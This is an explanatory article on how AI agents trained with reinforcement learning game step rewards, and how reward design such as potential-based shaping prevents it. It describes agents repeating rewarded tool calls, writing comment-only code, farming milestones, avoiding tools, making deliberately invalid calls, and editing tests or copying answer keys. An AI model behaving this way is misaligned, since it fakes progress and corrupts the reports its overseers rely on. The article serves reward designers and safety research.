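# How AI agents game step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning, and what prevents it

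## Step rewards in agent training, and what gaming them means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Developers of large language models now use it to train agents, here meaning language models that work on a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. The simplest reward, called the outcome reward, comes once, at the end, and depends on whether the agent did the task.

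On long tasks, an agent at the start of training seldom earns the outcome reward, so developers often add step rewards. A step reward, also called a dense or intermediate reward, is any reward given before the task ends, whether for an action, for reaching an intermediate state or for the judged quality of a step. Step rewards give the agent something to learn from when success is rare, but the agent can sometimes collect them without doing the task. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

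### How an agent learns from reward

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It consists of steps, which are the units the reward applies to. A step is usually a turn or a tool call for an agent, and a line of argument in mathematical reasoning. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning terms to text generation. The state is the prompt and everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the policy is the language model itself. When the model has tools, the state also includes the tools' output.

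Training tries to maximize the return, which is the total reward from a given step to the end of the rollout:

R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, so a reward counts in full whenever it arrives. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, every step of a successful rollout has a return of 1, including the wasted steps, and every step of a failed rollout has a return of 0, including the good ones.

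A return means little until there is something to compare it with. The advantage of a rollout or step is how much better it scored than a baseline, and training raises the probability of behaviour with positive advantage and lowers the probability of behaviour with negative advantage. Some algorithms train a second model to predict the return and use the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. It runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with each other. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, write the advantage of rollout i as

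A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / (std(R_1, …, R_G) + ε)

Here R_i is the rollout's total reward, G is the number of rollouts in the group, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The subtraction and division together are called group normalization.

Suppose an agent attempts a task in eight rollouts and succeeds in one, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The failures all get the same advantage, even if the agent stopped one command short of the answer in one and did nothing in another.

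### Why outcome reward alone wastes long tasks

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every numerator in the formula is zero, and so is every advantage. Such an all-fail group has no effect on the model, although the developer has paid for eight long rollouts. (A group in which every rollout succeeds teaches nothing either, but on hard tasks that almost never happens.)

How often this occurs depends on p, the probability that one rollout succeeds. If rollouts are independent, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, Hu and colleagues, who built a training set of long computing tasks called TEV-GYM, put the share of useless groups at 66% when p = 0.05 and 92% when p = 0.01. The same formula gives the other entries below.

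| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups are less likely to fail completely, but they require more rollouts. At p = 0.01, a developer needs 69 rollouts of one task to reduce the chance of an all-fail group to one half. The table also understates how often groups fail completely in real training sets, where some tasks are much harder than others. If half the tasks have p = 0.10 and the other half have p = 0, the average success rate is 0.05, but about 72% of groups of eight fail completely, compared with 66% when every task is equally hard.

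Developers who train on shorter tasks can discard all-fail groups and sample new ones, because such groups are rare on those tasks. Hu and colleagues put p for an untrained open model on long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower. At the lower end of that range, discarding all-fail groups removes most of the data, starting with the hardest tasks.

In one group that they plotted, eight rollouts tried to build a database from messy retail records. Two submitted an incomplete database, five reached the limit on text length, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. Outcome reward gave all eight a score of 0, whereas a reward for partial progress would have distinguished between them. This is the argument for step rewards, which produce differences within a group even when none of its rollouts completes the task. Group normalization then divides by the spread of the rewards, so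 small differences among failures can become advantages of ordinary size. Training will therefore be steered by whatever the step reward happens to measure.

### Where step rewards come from

Some step rewards come from a fixed rule that rewards an action. Yang and colleagues give the example of a regular expression, a text pattern that a program can match, which checks whether a response follows a required format. An agent designer could use the same kind of check to give a reward of 0.1 for every tool call with valid syntax. Such a rule takes little compute and always scores the same call the same way, but it doesn't check whether the call was useful.

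A milestone check instead gives partial credit when the work reaches a milestone, which is an intermediate state of the task that can be checked. In the retail example, the agent has to reconcile sales records, clean up the tables that describe customers and products, load the data and write two summary files. After every turn, a program grades the files in the agent's workspace by comparing them with a correct version that the agent cannot see, so any route to the same files earns the same credit. These checks are hard to build because somebody has to know what a correct intermediate state looks like, and for many tasks nobody knows that.

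When neither a rule nor a known state is available, developers use a learned scorer. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a rollout. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step i as r_i = R_θ(p, τ_{1:i−1}, τ_i), where p is now the problem, τ_{1:i−1} the steps so far and τ_i the step being scored. In the standard example, from mathematics, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of many written solutions, published the labels as the PRM800K dataset, and trained a scorer on them. Others have generated the labels automatically, for instance by sampling continuations and checking how they end. A general-purpose language model with a grading prompt can also score steps without special training.

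Two design choices in a PRM matter for what follows: what the label means and where a step begins and ends. As Liu and colleagues explain, the label can express a step's expected contribution to the final answer or only its local correctness. A PRM that scores only local correctness can be expected to give full marks to a true statement that doesn't help reach the answer. Step boundaries are harder to define because language models write in many styles. Some published methods score single tokens, while others merge neighbouring steps or cut the text where the model's confidence changes. An agent's tool calls are natural units, but the length of a line of reasoning depends on the model writing it.

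### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not advance the task. An agent can do this without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, even if it is useless. A failed rollout can also have a high step reward without any gaming. For example, an agent that actually completes four of six stages and then runs out of time has made the kind of progress the designer meant to reward with partial credit.

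The simplest form of gaming is repeating a rewarded action. If each valid search is rewarded with 0.1 and finishing the task with 1, an agent that runs twenty pointless searches gets 2.0. Repetition alone doesn't prove gaming, because a competent agent, like a programmer, reruns the same tests after each change. It is more likely to be gaming when the repeated calls neither change anything nor bring new information.

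An agent can also raise its reward by changing the number of steps without changing the substance. Suppose the reward is the sum of the step scores, and each step of a sound solution scores 0.8. The solution gets 4.0 if it is written in five steps and 8.0 if the same solution is split into ten. Averaging the scores stops the reward from growing with length alone, but padding a weak solution with safe, obvious lines still raises its average. If the reward depends on the worst step, or subtracts a penalty for each step, the agent gains instead by combining a doubtful step with a sound one.

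Milestones encourage a different behaviour, usually called milestone farming, in which the agent collects milestone or checklist credit, often repeatedly, without bringing the task nearer to completion. For example, a check that tests only whether the output database exists will accept an empty one. If the agent earns credit every time the item becomes true, it can delete the file and create it again to earn the credit twice.

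In the remaining form of gaming, the agent writes whatever a learned scorer rates highly. A PRM is an approximation fitted to limited examples, and an agent trained against it can learn to exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking when they supply the reward in live reinforcement learning. They attribute this to noisier scores, which may come from too few step-level labels. They also find that many reward models perform poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from the training data. Training an agent tends to cause such a shift, because the agent's writing changes as it learns. Their survey covers reasoning, so its warning extends to agents with tools only by analogy.

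These forms overlap in practice. If an agent restates the problem ten times and a learned scorer approves, the agent is repeating a rewarded action, padding its step count and exploiting the scorer's errors at the same time. Separating the forms is still useful to a designer because they need different fixes. For example, a cap on rewards per action does not address an empty database.

Tampering with the final test is a separate problem from gaming step rewards. An agent that edits the unit tests so that its broken program passes, or finds and copies the answer key, corrupts the outcome reward, so removing the step rewards would not stop it. When an agent games step rewards, the step total typically climbs while the true success rate stalls or falls, which is visible when the two are plotted together. After tampering, the recorded success rate also climbs, so detecting the tampering requires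 inspecting the work or running a test that the agent could not reach. Prevention mostly means restricting the agent's access to the tests and answers. Hu and colleagues, for example, leave all their grading code out of the files that the agent receives.

### Two early cases

Step rewards went wrong in this way long before language models. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). At each moment the agent received the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback for balancing was a penalty when it fell over, and it learned to balance after about 500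 falls on average.

Riding to a goal was harder. In their first experiments, the two researchers rewarded the agent for moving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it nearer to the goal and losing none on the rest. Toryn Klassen quoted the researchers' account of this in a 2016 lecture on Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper about step rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

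OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the better-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

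DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a goal easier to learn. The description fits the points' effect on the agent, but OpenAI had not added them for that purpose. OpenAI used the game's own score because it assumed that a high score meant a finished race. The fault therefore lay partly in what the reward left out. One remedy OpenAI proposed was human evaluation of whole episodes, and it thought a very small amount might have kept the boat from circling.

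## Calculating what a reward pays for repetition before training starts

A designer can find many loopholes before training by calculating two returns under the proposed reward. One is the return of the best honest rollout, in which the agent works on the task as intended. The other is the return of the best loop, in which the agent repeats whatever earns the most reward. If the loop's return is higher, training pushes the agent toward the loop once the agent has stumbled on it. This section relies on arithmetic and a mathematical theorem, not on experiments with language models.

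### A coding agent that runs tests

Suppose a coding agent has 40 steps to repair a bug. It earns 1 for a correct fix and, to encourage testing, 0.05 for each test run, with no discounting. An honest attempt runs the tests four times and succeeds half the time, so its expected return is 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.7. An agent that only runs the tests, once at every step, earns 40 × 0.05 = 2.0, which is more than the 1.2 an honest agent would earn even if it always fixed the bug.

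The agent can also combine the loop with the task. Suppose the honest attempt takes 16 steps, 12 of them for reading and editing code. The agent can do that work and use the other 28 steps to run tests before it submits, for an expected return of 0.5 + 28 × 0.05 = 1.9. If its success rate later rises to 100%, this padded attempt earns 2.4, more than the pure loop. The success rate would then look excellent, even though the agent runs the tests 24 more times than it needs to.

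Reducing the reward per run helps, but the largest safe value is lower than a designer might expect. With a reward of c per run and a success probability of p, the honest attempt earns p + 4c on average and the pure loop earns 40c, so the honest attempt earns more only if c is below p/36. At p = 0.5 the limit is about 0.014. At p = 0.05, which is realistic for an untrained agent on a hard task, it is about 0.0014. If the designer chooses c = 0.01 based on the trained agent's expected success rate, the untrained agent earns 0.09 for trying and 0.40 for looping, so it may never learn to do the task. The calculation should therefore use the success rate at the start of training.

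Discounting doesn't solve the problem either, because it shrinks the late reward for the fix more than the early rewards for test runs. At γ = 0.9, forty test runs are worth about 0.49. A fix at step 16 is worth about 0.21, so an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth less than 0.3, even counting its own test runs.

Suppose the designer rewards only the first four test runs. The loop now earns 0.2, while the honest attempt still earns 0.7. Both get the same 0.2 for test runs, so the honest attempt earns more at any success rate above zero.

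### Paying for tests that pass

The designer might instead reward results, giving 0.1 for each newly passing test and subtracting nothing when a test breaks. The agent can then break a working test with one edit and repair it with the next. Twenty such pairs fill the 40 steps and earn 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. The simulated bicycle circled for the same reason. If the designer also subtracts 0.1 for each break, every pair adds up to 0.

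The table compares the four rules. For the last two, we assume that the bug makes one test fail and that the agent makes this test pass whenever it succeeds.

| Reward in addition to 1 for the fix | Honest attempt | Pure loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every test run | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 for each of the first four test runs | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 for each newly passing test, no debit | 0.55 | 2.0 |
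| 0.10 for each newly passing test, 0.10 debit for each break | 0.55 | 0 |

To find such loops in another reward, the designer can work out, for each rewarded event, what the agent must do to earn that reward again. The loop's return is roughly the net reward per cycle, divided by the steps per cycle and multiplied by the steps available. Running tests earns 0.05 per one-step cycle, and breaking and repairing a test earns 0.10 per two-step cycle. Both average 0.05 per step, so both come to 2.0.

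If there is no step limit, any positive net reward for repetition is too much. Klassen's lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues has an example in which every move subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than the goal is worth.

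### Potential-based shaping

The debit for broken tests is a special case of a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of the task. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the coding agent, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of passing tests. With γ = 1, the agent gains 0.1 for each failing test it makes pass, loses 0.1 for each passing test it breaks, and gets nothing for an edit that changes no test result.

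The discounted total is easy to calculate, because almost everything cancels. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, it is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. For a rollout of T steps, this telescoping sum equals γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the route between the first and last states doesn't affect the total.

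If the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, the rollout's total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every rollout from that starting state, whatever the agent does, so the shaping reward cannot change which behaviour earns the most. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this as the property that stops the bicycle from circling. The paper also corrects the common overstatement that loops earn no shaping reward. Single steps of a loop can earn a large shaping reward, but looping cannot raise the rollout's total shaping reward.

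### The theorem and why it holds

An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected return. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward does not change which policies are optimal.

The telescoping sum gives the intuition, and the proof makes it precise for each decision. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this value into the next reward and the value of the best action after that:

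Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here R is the ordinary reward, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. After regrouping,

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on the right-hand side is the shaping reward F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action remains the best. If the coding agent is in a state with potential 0.4 and has two actions worth 0.6 and 0.3, shaping changes their values to 0.2 and −0.1, and the gap is still 0.3.

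The same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay equally close to optimal. This matters because training rarely reaches an optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any transformation without the potential form, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not rule out every other step reward, because a designer who knows how a particular task works may still find one that is safe for that task.

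### Leaving out the discount factor

A designer may be tempted to pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a natural measure of progress. When training discounts later rewards, this leaves a small profit in every loop. Take a loop that goes from potential 0 to potential 1 and back:

| Form | Step up | Step down, after discounting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | −γ | 1 − γ |
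| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | γ | −γ | 0 |

In the plain form, the agent receives the gain one step before the loss, so discounting shrinks the loss more. At γ = 0.99, the first loop yields a net reward of 0.01. Twenty loops in 40 steps yield about 0.17, whereas a 5% chance of earning 1 for a fix at step 16 is worth about 0.04. At γ = 0.9, twenty loops yield 0.52.

The two forms are identical when γ = 1. Hu and colleagues do not discount, so they use the plain difference in TEV without creating this loophole. A designer who copies their formula into a trainer that does discount has to put γ back.

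The correct form can also look faulty when the designer checks only part of a rollout. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the agent waits at distance 1. At γ = 0.99, each waiting step earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01, so the agent seems to be rewarded for waiting. But if the rollout ends at potential 0, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent waited for thirty steps or for none. The loop calculation therefore has to include the shaping reward for the last step of the rollout.

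### When the final potential is not zero

The cancellation leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which a reward designer has to deal with. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step adds the potential of the new state and the following step subtracts it. No step follows the last state, so its potential stays in the agent's total reward unless it is zero.

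Suppose that ten tests fail at the start and that a correct fix makes all ten pass. The agent can choose a quick patch, which always gets nine tests to pass but never fixes the bug, or a rewrite, which fixes the bug 40% of the time and otherwise leaves all ten tests failing. With only an outcome reward of 1 for fixing the bug, the patch earns 0 and the rewrite earns 0.4 on average. If the agent also keeps the final potential of 0.1 per passing test, the patch earns 0.9 and the rewrite 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, so training favours the patch. Setting the final potential to zero returns the rewards to 0 and 0.4. A smaller potential can also put the rewrite ahead. At a quarter of the size, the patch earns 0.225 and the rewrite 0.5.

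Setting the final potential to zero means that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. This must also happen when the agent runs out of steps. If the code subtracts the potential only when the agent submits, the agent with nine passing tests ends with 0 if it submits and 0.9 if it runs out of steps, so it learns not to submit. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a fix from earlier research that sets the potential to zero at the last time step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in.

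Without discounting, the final potential can be any constant, not just zero, as long as it is the same for every ending. Klassen's undiscounted example gives the goal a potential of 9, which does no harm because every rollout eventually ends there. With discounting, a final potential of c contributes γ^T c, which depends on the length of the rollout, so the agent can gain by ending earlier or later. The guarantee also fails when the agent's choices determine the final potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits the rule that the final potential should be zero to Grzes's *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

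The reward for running tests shows why this condition matters. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the history of visited states, so Φ can be 0.05 times the number of test runs so far. With γ = 1, the difference in potential equals the original reward of 0.05 per run, and the agent still gets 2.0 from the loop, all of it as final potential. Rewarding only the first four runs limits the final potential to 0.2. Protection comes from subtracting the potential at the end, or at least keeping it small. Writing the reward as a difference of potentials isn't enough, because with γ = 1 a designer can write any running total that way.

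*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* points out that if the shaping reward is taken back at the end of an episode and the only ordinary reward is for reaching the goal, every rollout that misses the goal gets the same return. In GRPO, when the advantage depends on a rollout's total reward, a group in which every rollout fails therefore still has identical rewards and teaches the agent nothing. With γ = 1, the shaping reward adds the same constant to every rollout within any group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Potential-based shaping with a zero final potential can then help only if the training algorithm also assigns credit within a rollout, for instance by using a second model that predicts the return from each state.

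Some researchers give up the guarantee for this reason. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves the final potential in place to speed up learning, and Hu and colleagues keep it so that failed attempts still differ in reward. Another option is Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, an algorithm described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which gradually reduces the shaping reward during training so that the original optimal policies are optimal again by the end.

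### When the agent controls the potential

The proof also assumes that Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, which can fail if the potential depends on what the agent writes. Suppose the coding agent estimates its chance of success at every step, and the reward uses that estimate as the potential. An agent that writes 10% at first and 90% at the end earns 0.8 without editing a file. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the agent still gains by starting low, because a first estimate of 10% leads to a total of −0.1 and a first estimate of 80% leads to −0.8. The estimates cancel completely only if the designer also fixes the starting potential before the agent writes anything.

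Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a real reward of this kind. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent received 0.1 times the change in this score, so the total always stayed between -0.1 and 0.1. Wang notes that the theorem does not apply here because the potential is a score of the agent's own predictions. Training with this reward under standard group normalization collapsed.

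The same difficulty arises when the designer calculates the potential from the agent's current policy or its own value estimates. Two policies then have different potentials, and the constants no longer match. Bahrpeyma explains that treating the learner's parameters as part of the state can restore a formal guarantee. But that guarantee applies to a different and far larger problem, and he says nobody should claim it for the original task.

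Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state also need a correction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping then lowers the learned values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. The agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, or it may choose the wrong one. This limits the shortcut of automatically converting an arbitrary bonus into a potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Harutyunyan and colleagues published such a conversion in 2015, and Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it can change the optimal policy.

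A potential can change over time without breaking the theorem, provided the same version values a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form as γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s), where k numbers the versions of the potential. Suppose γ = 1 and the old version gives a state 0.5 on arrival, but an update lowers this to 0.3 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.5 and loses only 0.3, so it keeps an unearned 0.2. A designer can avoid this mismatch by updating the potential only between rollouts and scoring each whole rollout with one version.

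### When the potential does not measure progress

The theorem holds even if the potential is a poor measure of progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the shaped task ranks policies in the same order whether or not the potential is correct, as long as it is zero whenever an episode ends. If the designer meets that condition and otherwise sets Φ to the number of lines the coding agent has written, the optimal policies are still the ones that fix the bug.

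Early training would still suffer. A 2003 result by Wiewiora, which Bahrpeyma summarizes, helps explain why. For a simple learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the table with Φ as a first guess. The guess saves time if it is good, but otherwise it misleads the agent until experience corrects it. A large language model has no such table, so the equivalence is only a guide to what happens in agent training. If developers stop training early, the agent may still be writing lines of code. If they let the agent keep the final potential, more training won't help, because the agent actually earns more by writing more lines.

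The ideal potential for each state would be the best return still obtainable from it. For a coding agent that earns only the outcome reward, undiscounted, this is the probability that the best possible policy would fix the bug from that state. Each step's reward would then immediately show whether the step had raised or lowered that probability. Nobody knows the probability in advance, so designers approximate it.

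Klassen's lecture on Ng and colleagues describes the potentials they chose for a grid world where every move gives a reward of −1. In the simplest version, the agent has to reach the opposite corner, and an attempted move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining moves by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a second version, the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the moves needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 40, the potential rises by 8 with each flag, from −36 at the start to −4 after the fourth. The state records which flags the agent has collected, so the agent cannot gain the 8 for the same flag twice.

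The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential, which in theory should make no difference, and found that it measurably improved training with neural networks.

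## Rewards for actions: repeated and empty tool calls

A step reward can be given for calling a tool, writing the call in valid syntax, or getting it to run without an error. The earlier arithmetic about test runs and a small experiment both suggest that such rewards encourage repetition. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to direct a code-writing language model, whose weights stayed fixed. The controller chose actions such as running the tests or stopping. Under a hand-designed step reward, test runs made up 31% of its actions, compared with 8% under a reward that took costs into account. The average rollout grew from 5.2 to 14.5 steps, and the controller solved none of the held-out problems in any of the five training runs.

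Limiting the number of rewarded test runs removes the gain from this kind of repetition. But the controller could only choose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent also writes the content of each call, which gives it other ways to collect the reward.

### Calls that run but do nothing

*DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images and can write Python code to process them. In a first experiment, its developers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text. The model's early code was often faulty, and it soon stopped writing code and answered directly. The developers then added a bonus for generating code. At first the model wrote correct, runnable code, but it eventually wrote exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

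*CodeDance* (2025) reports the same result from a reward for every successful tool call. Python ignores comments, so a program made only of comments runs without an error. If real code runs 70% of the time and each successful call earns 0.1, real code earns an average of 0.07 per call, while a comment-only program earns 0.1. The comment-only calls also inflated the rate of successful tool use, so a developer watching that rate would have seen an improvement.

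Limiting the number of rewarded calls would not have helped with Qwen2.5-VL, which already made only one call per question. The designer could remove comments from the code and give no reward if nothing is left, but the agent could then write a line that prints the number 1. A stronger check is to test what the code produced, for example whether it returned a new image that isn't blank.

DeepEyesV2 instead dropped the bonus. It first fine-tuned the model on worked examples from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and error-free code. It then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalized format errors. The score on V*, a test of finding small details in images, rose from 78.5 after fine-tuning to 81.8 after reinforcement learning. The paper did not test the bonus on the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether a model that already knows how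 to use the tool would still learn to write empty code.

### Paying once for each distinct call

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools*, designed a bonus with both problems in mind. They studied agents that operate a desktop computer, either by clicking on screenshots or by calling text tools that act on an application directly, such as a tool that sets the value of a spreadsheet cell. Their base model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, called a tool on only 55 of 309 tasks, although tools could have helped on 230.

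The bonus pays for a call only if all of the following hold:

- The call runs without an error.
- The tool is not read-only, meaning that it is able to change something.
- The same tool with the same arguments has not appeared earlier in the rollout.

The rule does not require the task to succeed. Fan and colleagues add the bonus to the advantage of the individual step, after group normalization:

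A_t = (1/T) × (R − mean) / std + 0.1 × b_t

Here R is the rollout's ordinary reward, mostly +1 for success or −1 for failure, T is its number of steps, and b_t is 1 if step t earns the bonus and 0 otherwise. They found that a bonus inside R shrank to about 0.0001 per step and had no effect. Outside R, the 0.1 bonus is larger than the outcome term, which is typically about 0.07 per step. A call that earns the bonus in a failed rollout can therefore have an advantage of −0.07 + 0.1 = +0.03, so training makes the call more likely.

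The bonus raised the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent used a tool from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps. The increase persisted when the agent always chose its most probable output, so it was not an effect of random sampling. But across 48 held-out tasks, the agent made no lasting gain on any that it had previously failed, and its accuracy on the seven held-out spreadsheet tasks suited to tools stayed at its starting level.

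Between 98% and 100% of calls ran successfully, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls with text patterns and none of 16 format conversions did what the task required. The server reports success even if a search pattern matches nothing and the document is unchanged. Such a call still qualifies for the bonus, because the rule checks whether the tool can change something, not whether it did. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks examples of correct calls and that a better reward would not supply them. They trained each configuration only once, and the bonus run used 24 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

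Trivially varied arguments would probably also evade the rule, though Fan and colleagues do not report testing this. An agent could set a cell to 1, then 2, then 3, and each call would count as new. With 50 steps available, it could earn the bonus almost 50 times. The published run shows no clear sign of this. The share of steps with a tool call rose 4.7-fold, while the share of spreadsheet tasks with at least one call rose elevenfold. If both figures cover the same tasks, the agent made calls in more rollouts rather than making more calls in each one. However, 23 training steps may be too few for an agent to learn to vary its arguments this way.

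A designer can close this loophole by comparing the document before and after each call and limiting how many changes earn the bonus. Rewarding the net change, as potential-based shaping does, also removes the gain from repetition, but it helps only if the designer can tell useful changes from useless ones.

### When avoiding tools earns more

A reward that discourages excessive calls can go wrong in the other direction. ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions about images. It can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image, up to eight times per question. The original reward was

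R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool score

The tool score was 1 for zero or one call and fell as the number of calls rose above one. The model learned never to call the tool.

The tool score treated zero calls and one call equally, so it doesn't explain this alone. The consistency score favoured making no calls. It averaged two judgements: whether the model's reasoning supported its answer, and whether the last cropped image showed enough to answer the question. A model that never cropped an image avoided the second judgement, so cropping could lower the reward, and could raise it only by leading to a better answer. Answering directly was therefore safer early in training, when many crops were poor.

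ScienceOne AI made two changes. It added a bonus that pays once if the model uses at least one tool, and it set the tool score for zero calls to 0. The new reward is

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × tool score + 0.1 × bonus

The tool score for n calls (1 ≤ n ≤ 8) is ½(1 + cos((n − 1)π/7)). It falls slowly at first, from 1 for one call to 0.95 for two, then to 0.61 for four and 0 for eight. The table compares three rollouts with correct answers and sound reasoning, assuming that consistency depends only on the reasoning when there is no crop.

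| Rollout | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The revised reward removes the advantage of never using the tool. But it gives a useless crop 0.05 more than no crop, so it favours a call even when the model could answer without one. This contradicts ScienceOne AI's claim that its design encourages tool use only when it helps. The fixed bonus does keep the model from earning more by repeating the call, since every call after the first lowers the tool score.

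ScienceOne AI presents reward curves from before and after the change as evidence that it worked, and reports that the model no longer collapsed into using no tools. The curves do not show how many crops were useful. The whole final training stage, with the revised reward, raised the score on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, from 86.4 to 91.4, but ScienceOne AI gives no result for the same stage with the original reward.

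Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

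Suppose a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1. If Composer succeeds with probability p, an honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average and a broken call earns 0, so the broken call is better whenever p is below one half. Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly. It lowers the probability of honest attempts that fail, and some of that probability shifts to broken calls, which training never makes less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call then earns −1, so an honest attempt is always at least as good.

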